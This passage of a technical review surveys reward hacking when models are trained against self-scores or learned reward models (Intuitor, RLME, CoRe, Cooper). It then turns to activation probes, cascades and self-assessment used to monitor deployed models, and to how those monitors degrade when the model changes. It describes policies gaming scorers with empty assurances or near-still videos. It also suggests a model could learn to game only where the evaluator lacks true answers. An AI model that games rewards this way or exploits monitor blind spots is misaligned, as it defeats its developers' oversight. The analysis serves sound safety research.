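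Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these prompts anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also contribute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an empty assurance raises the probability of "Yes" for a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.99. This adds 0.095 to the reward per answer, or 9.4 over 99 prompts. If the evaluator is given the true answer to one more problem and assigns "Yes" a probability of one in a million, the wrong answer reduces the reward by 13.8. A single prompt can therefore outweigh the gains from a habit that the policy uses on every prompt. A habit limited to problems where the evaluator isn't given the true answer would avoid this penalty, and a more capable model might learn to tell the two kinds of problem apart by topic or format.

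Rentschler and Roberts also trained a model on reading comprehension with two rewards, one for matching the known answer and one based on the model's own judgement of whether the passage supported its answer. On a separate test of whether a model follows the text it is given, accuracy was 70.4% with both rewards and 61.8% with the known-answer reward alone. Average accuracy on the training tasks was lower with both rewards (57.0% versus 62.1%), mainly because accuracy halved on one dataset.

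### A video generator that shares features with its scorer

In video generation, a scorer with its own weights can still depend on the model being trained. Su, Han and colleagues (2026) studied such a reward model in *CORE*, using Wan2.1, an open video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. A small network, the reward head, takes features from the generator's eighth block as input, so it can score a video without first decoding the generator's internal representation into finished video. But the head and the generator share a backbone, so each update to the generator also changes the head's input.

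With a fixed reward model, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while the share of videos with noticeable motion fell from 68% to 28%. The average score of real videos hardly changed, from 0.55 to 0.54, so the fixed scorer was overrating the generator's new outputs rather than video in general.

Su and colleagues' method, CoRe, updates the head and the generator in turn:

1. With the generator fixed, the head takes ten training steps, each on newly generated video. It learns to score a good real video above both the generated one and a poor real one.
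2. With the head fixed, the generator takes one step to improve its score. The gradient passes through the head into the shared features.

CoRe's setup resembles the experiments with updated probes but adds three restraints. First, training stops pushing up a generated video's score once it matches that of a real video for the same prompt, which happened on 44% of generator steps. Second, a term called the kernel anchor keeps the features of generated videos close to those of the matching real ones. Third, the generator continues its original training on real video, which Su and colleagues say also slows the drift of the shared features.

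Updating the head alone was not enough. In runs with a fixed target score and no kernel anchor, the share of videos with motion first rose to between 84% and 90%, then fell below 20%. The generator was producing nearly still videos, which score well on frame-to-frame consistency. The target was 0.9, but the head gave both real and generated videos about 0.55, so the generator never reached the target and remained under pressure to raise its score.

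In the fairest comparison, each run starts from the same checkpoint and trains the generator for 100 more steps. With the fixed target, 57% of videos had motion at the end, compared with 69% when the target was the score of a matching real video. Adding the kernel anchor raised the figure to 82–85% in later checkpoints. These tests do not isolate the term that slows feature drift, so its contribution to the stability is unknown.

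The evidence for an overall improvement is mixed. In the main results, CoRe averages 84.1 over six quality measures, compared with 81.4 for the original generator. But the appendix lists two CoRe runs at the same step, with averages of 81.0 and 81.4. The generator received at most about 300 updates in those runs. The run without the kernel anchor at the same learning rate still looked healthy after 200 generator updates and had collapsed by 550, so CoRe's tests were too short to show that it lasts longer.

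### A separate reward model that learns during training

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a reward model that estimates whether the policy's solution is correct, given the problem and the true answer. The reward model shares no weights with the policy, so any benefit from updating it must come from helping it score new kinds of answers.

At each step, a simple program compares the policy's final answers with the true one. It accepts only 63% of correct solutions, because many are in an unexpected format, but 96% of those it accepts are correct. Cooper takes one accepted solution and has another language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the original above the altered version.

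Without these updates, the reward model failed near step 120, when its scores for the policy's solutions jumped to nearly 1 and accuracy dropped. By the end, the policy's accuracy on five mathematics tests averaged 29%, down from about 55% before training. (Hong and colleagues print 38.9%, but that is not the average of the five scores they list.) With the updates, accuracy reached 58.0%, slightly better than the 57.5% reached with the strict program alone as the reward.

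The updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout. The static one started at 89.4% and still failed badly, so benchmark accuracy did not show which of the two was safe to train against. They differed in how they scored the policy's new answers. It is less clear how the updates closed the loophole, because Cooper never labels the policy's misleading answers as wrong and instead makes all its bad examples by rewriting good ones.

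### Why updating helps in some cases and not in others

Cooper's reward model changes because it learns from its mistakes, whereas Intuitor's scorer changes because it shares weights with a policy trained to raise its score. No step in Intuitor's training checks the model's confidence against correct answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

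| Scorer | Outside information | How often the scorer changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitor | None | Every policy step | Stable in short runs, but accuracy later fell in all three of Lu and colleagues' models |
| RLME, live | None | Every policy step | Late collapse |
| RLME, live, with some true answers | True answers on 1% or 10% of prompts | Every policy step | Little or no decline in the extended run |
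| CoRe without the kernel anchor, fixed target | Good and poor real videos | Repeatedly between generator steps | Collapse |
| CoRe | Good and poor real videos | About ten times per generator step | No collapse in a short run |
| Cooper | True answers and a checking program | Every policy step | No collapse in ten passes through the data |

Outside information explains most of the pattern, but it was not enough in the CoRe runs without the kernel anchor. The labels in those runs marked every generated video as worse than a good real one but did not rank the generated videos against each other. The head could learn to recognise generated video without learning much about its quality. The poor real videos were meant to prevent this, but they did not show the new faults that training was creating. Cooper's good examples, by contrast, come from the current policy, and its checks distinguish right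 answers from wrong ones.

A live self-score changes at every training step and still goes wrong, so frequent updates do not make up for missing information. Speed matters when the updates correct the scorer's errors. A policy can exploit a fixed scorer within about 100 steps, so corrections that arrive every 500 steps would come too late.

Another safeguard is to test each change before using it. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models for creative writing and roleplay, which have no true answers. A separate language model judges the responses, and every five steps another part of the system looks for faults in the scoring rules and proposes changes. The system tries the old and new rules on the same recent responses, and keeps the old ones if no proposal does better. Scores on the two tasks rose by 2.1 and 4.8 points over the starting models. This comparison can catch a revision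 that makes scoring worse, but only if the system has correctly identified which responses deserve a lower score.

The risk is greater when a single model writes problems, solves them and judges the solutions, as in *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A mistaken approval rewards bad reasoning, and the system may store the problem and train on it again. Wei and colleagues give less weight to low-confidence judgements. This reduces the harm from those judgements but not from confident mistakes, which training on self-generated rewards can make more common.

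Most reports of stability come from short runs. Intuitor looked sound at 58 steps, and He and colleagues' most stable settings lasted for around 1,000. Among the methods here that rely on the policy's own judgement, only RLME with some true answers remained largely stable when its researchers deliberately extended training past the point of collapse. To find out whether a changing scorer will last, a developer has to train well beyond the point where accuracy levels off and measure accuracy with answers that the scorer did not supply.

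## Probes in deployed systems and how they are kept up to date

Developers who monitor live traffic often use a probe as the first stage of a cascade. Scoring activations takes little compute, so the probe can check every conversation and pass only the doubtful cases to a monitor that needs more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's internal traffic. Its stages are activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, automated investigation and finally people. A deployed model's weights stay fixed between releases, so feature drift happens all at once when the developer switches to a new version.

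### What a cascade costs and what it misses

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A large monitor costs one cent per request, and a probe costs a ten-thousandth of that. If the monitor checks every request, it costs $1,000 a day and, with a 95% detection rate, misses 50 harmful requests.

The developer now adds a probe and sends the monitor only the requests that score above a threshold. The probe flags 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, so the monitor reads 900 + 4,950 = 5,850 requests. The daily cost falls to about $59. The system misses 145 harmful requests, 100 that the probe doesn't flag and 45 that the monitor misjudges.

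Then a new model version lowers the probe's scores. The table assumes that the drop is half a standard deviation, and that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width.

| | Before the update | All scores fall | Only harmful requests' scores fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests sent to the monitor | 900 | 780 | 780 |
| Harmless requests sent to the monitor | 4,950 | 1,584 | 4,950 |
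| Daily cost | $59 | $24 | $57 |
| Harmful requests missed | 145 | 259 | 259 |

If all scores fall, the system misses almost 80% more harmful requests but costs 60% less. A third of the requests that reach the monitor are harmful, up from 15%, so the probe seems more precise. The developer could notice the drop in volume and lower the threshold until the monitor again received 5,850 requests, which would fully reverse a uniform shift. But if only harmful requests score lower, the volume falls by just 2%. A random audit of unflagged requests could reveal the problem.

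Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds in their cascade for Gemini. The system accepts the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and consults a language model only when the score falls in between. If the probe's scores drop, some requests that it would have flagged by itself go to the language model, which adds computation. Others fall below the lower threshold and no longer get a second check, which reduces computation.

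McKenzie and colleagues instead rank requests by score and send a fixed share from the middle of the ranking to the larger monitor. A uniform drop in scores would not change which requests are sent. However, half of the examples in their test sets were high-stakes, so the middle of the ranking was a sensible place to find doubtful cases. In traffic that is 99% harmless, nearly everything in the middle would be harmless, and a developer would have to look nearer the top.

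### From test data to real traffic

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe, a research system, on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested it on other material, including medical notes and dialogues. At a 1% false positive rate, the best language-model monitor caught 55% of high-stakes cases, compared with 43% for the best probe. The researchers concluded that neither the probes nor most of the other monitors could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. A probe used as a first filter could run at a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches many more cases. In the example above, a rate of 20% would raise the daily cost to about $200, a fifth of the cost of checking everything.

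Adding only 32 labelled examples from the intended setting to the training data improved the probe. With more examples, it outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B monitor. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 real examples. Adapting a probe to new kinds of text this way takes little labelled data, but the underlying model did not change in these tests, so they provide little evidence about feature drift.

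Google has put probes into production. Kramár and colleagues write that these were informed by their study of probes that read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as monitors made by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also tested cascades, which combine a probe with Flash. One made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Another, which sent 8% of prompts to Flash, had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

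Long prompts were a particular problem. Suppose each token in a ten-token harmful passage scores 4 and every other token scores −1. The average is 1.5 in a 20-token prompt but −0.95 in a 1,000-token prompt, so a probe that averages over all tokens misses the passage in the longer one. Kramár and colleagues' preferred design averages over short windows and keeps the highest result, which is 4 in both prompts. They changed the design partly because training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much. Multi-turn conversations and known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) remained difficult.

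*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research roundup, compares this work with a similar cascade from Anthropic. Anthropic's probes read all layers instead of one, and check the user's message and the model's reply together for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's probes read only the user's input, so training Gemini can change how the model represents a request but not what users write. Because Anthropic's probes also read replies, training can change both the text they read and how the model represents it, as it would in a training loop.

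### A probe for long agent sessions

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe reads the activations entering one layer at every token and keeps a running summary of the conversation, so each score also reflects what came before. The researchers divided conversations into chunks, such as a single request or action, and had a language model label over a million chunks as harmful or harmless, so the probe could learn which part of a conversation was harmful.

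With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. For whole conversations, the two were nearly equal, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe's main advantage was therefore in finding where the harm occurred, which matters if the system must interrupt the model at the right moment. The same labelling procedure produced the training and test labels, so the probe had also learned the standard used to grade it.

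The probe needs about 0.7 million arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 208 billion for Kimi K3, but it slows a working system more than that difference would imply. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on one of Beam's four processors reduced output by 4.8% and lengthened the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor only for the probe cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but required a quarter more hardware. Alfano and colleagues built the probe into two standard serving programs, but do not clearly state whether it already screens customers' conversations.

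The same thresholds gave very different false positive rates on different kinds of traffic:

| Source of the conversations | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test campaign | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan, a data vendor | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary coding sessions | – | 0.6% |

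The Gray Swan figure for harmless conversations is very uncertain, with a standard error of almost 9 points, but the gap between deployment data and coding sessions is well established. A developer who saw the share of flagged conversations rise could not tell from that alone whether the model or its users had changed.

The probe was much weaker on other data when it was trained only on the synthetic campaign. Alfano and colleagues measured this with a version of AUC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%, where 0.5 is still chance and 1 is perfect. On deployment and vendor conversations, the probe scored 0.698 after training on synthetic data alone and 0.836 after training on a mixture of about the same size. The language-model monitors were better than the probe on standalone requests at low false positive rates.

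### Monitors that turn activations into text

A probe can detect only the property it was trained on. Anthropic has also developed tools that describe activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models for this purpose:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation from the model under study, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description.
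2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, and trains the reconstructor to reduce its error.

The reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true, and some contain false details. For example, given a text about a dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more reliable if it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

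The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activations indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

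Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that tools for translating activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for using them anyway is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning is less useful to a monitor. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

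The compute these tools require limits how widely developers can use them. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* notes that interpreting a single activation can take hundreds of generated tokens, and recommends using the descriptions to suggest hypotheses that other methods then check. In a cascade, the tools would therefore run after a filter that needs less compute, or on a small sample of traffic.

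### When the model version changes

Alfano and colleagues' probe works with one particular model and requires access to its activations. They do not describe how to move it to a later version of Beam. The developer could reuse the existing labels to refit the probe, but would have to run the training conversations, about 2.1 billion tokens, through the new model to get new activations. Realignment needs only unlabelled text and might avoid much of that work if the drift is simple.

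The old conversations may still be good enough for refitting a probe. Alfano and colleagues trained one probe on conversations generated by Beam and another on conversations generated by a DeepSeek model, using Beam's activations for both. On Beam's conversations, the first probe scored 0.926 and the second 0.897. The loss may be smaller between successive versions of one model, if they write more alike than Beam and DeepSeek do. New tasks or new kinds of misuse would still require new labels.

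Kramár and colleagues fit a probe to one model's activations, try many random starting points, and set the threshold on separate validation data. They give no schedule for repeating these steps when Gemini changes. Because results vary between starting points, a refitted probe can be better or worse than the old one by chance. A developer should therefore compare several refitted probes on validation data before replacing the old one.

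OpenAI evaluates its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. For a probe, replaying a recorded incident through the old and new models isolates feature drift, while current traffic also tests the probe on new behaviour.

Replacing the activation-to-text tools takes more resources than replacing a probe, because the verbaliser and reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study and then need training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them for three Claude models. A developer could try an old verbaliser on a new model's activations, but fluent descriptions would not show that it still worked, because a verbaliser can produce plausible text that misdescribes the activations.

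Anthropic also has a monitor with no separate classifier to refit. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the system keeps the model's intermediate results from the conversation, so Claude does not have to read it again. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possible misuse, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

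Zhang and colleagues argue that the assessments improve as the models do. A new version replaces the assistant and its assessor together, so any new blind spot could affect both. The developer can detect some of these blind spots by comparing each version with the same outside classifier, but would miss errors the classifier shares.

### Where flagged traffic goes

Developers can use flagged conversations to improve the monitor, the model or both, but only training the model on them creates the loop described at the start. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment, in use since June 2026, has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Improving those classifiers does not by itself change Claude's weights. If Anthropic also rewarded Claude based on its own assessments, they would become a live self-score, with the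 weaknesses described in the previous section.

Reflection AI similarly drew more than half of the conversations used to train its probe from deployment data, although a monitor had not necessarily flagged them. Alfano and colleagues leave using probes during model training to future work, both for tracking harmful behaviour and as a possible training signal. They consider it an open question whether the probe would remain reliable if training optimised its scores. Kramár and colleagues describe a score above the threshold as triggering a safeguard in place of the normal response, so its immediate effect is on that conversation and not on the model's training.

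People can also use information from activations to change training. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The activation-to-text descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. Correcting such examples would change the next model's features. But the researchers confirmed the problem in the data itself, so a mistaken description would have wasted their time without affecting the training.

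### What deployment reports can establish

Reports from working systems are the best evidence of how much computation and delay a detector adds. Researchers can count arithmetic operations in a laboratory experiment, but Alfano and colleagues had to run a full serving system to measure the delay before the first token. Such reports can also show how well a detector works on real traffic, which synthetic tests can overstate.

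Measured accuracy on real traffic depends on who supplies the labels. In conversations that contained some harm, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless. When the researchers read these chunks, many appeared to be harmful, so some of the apparent false alarms were labelling errors. Zhang and colleagues' 78% measures agreement with another classifier and leaves out any harmful conversation that classifier missed. The UK's AI Security Institute cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

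Reports of this kind cannot show why a probe's flag rate changed when the flagged traffic is used for training. Suppose a developer trains a new version of a model on flagged conversations, and the share that the probe flags falls from 5% to 3%. The model may have become safer, or it may have learned to write harmful answers that the probe misses. The features may also have drifted for unrelated reasons, or some harmful users may have left.

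To find out whether training on flagged traffic was responsible, the developer would need to train a matched version without the flagged conversations and randomly assign users to the two versions. Monitoring more traffic from a single released version would not provide this comparison.
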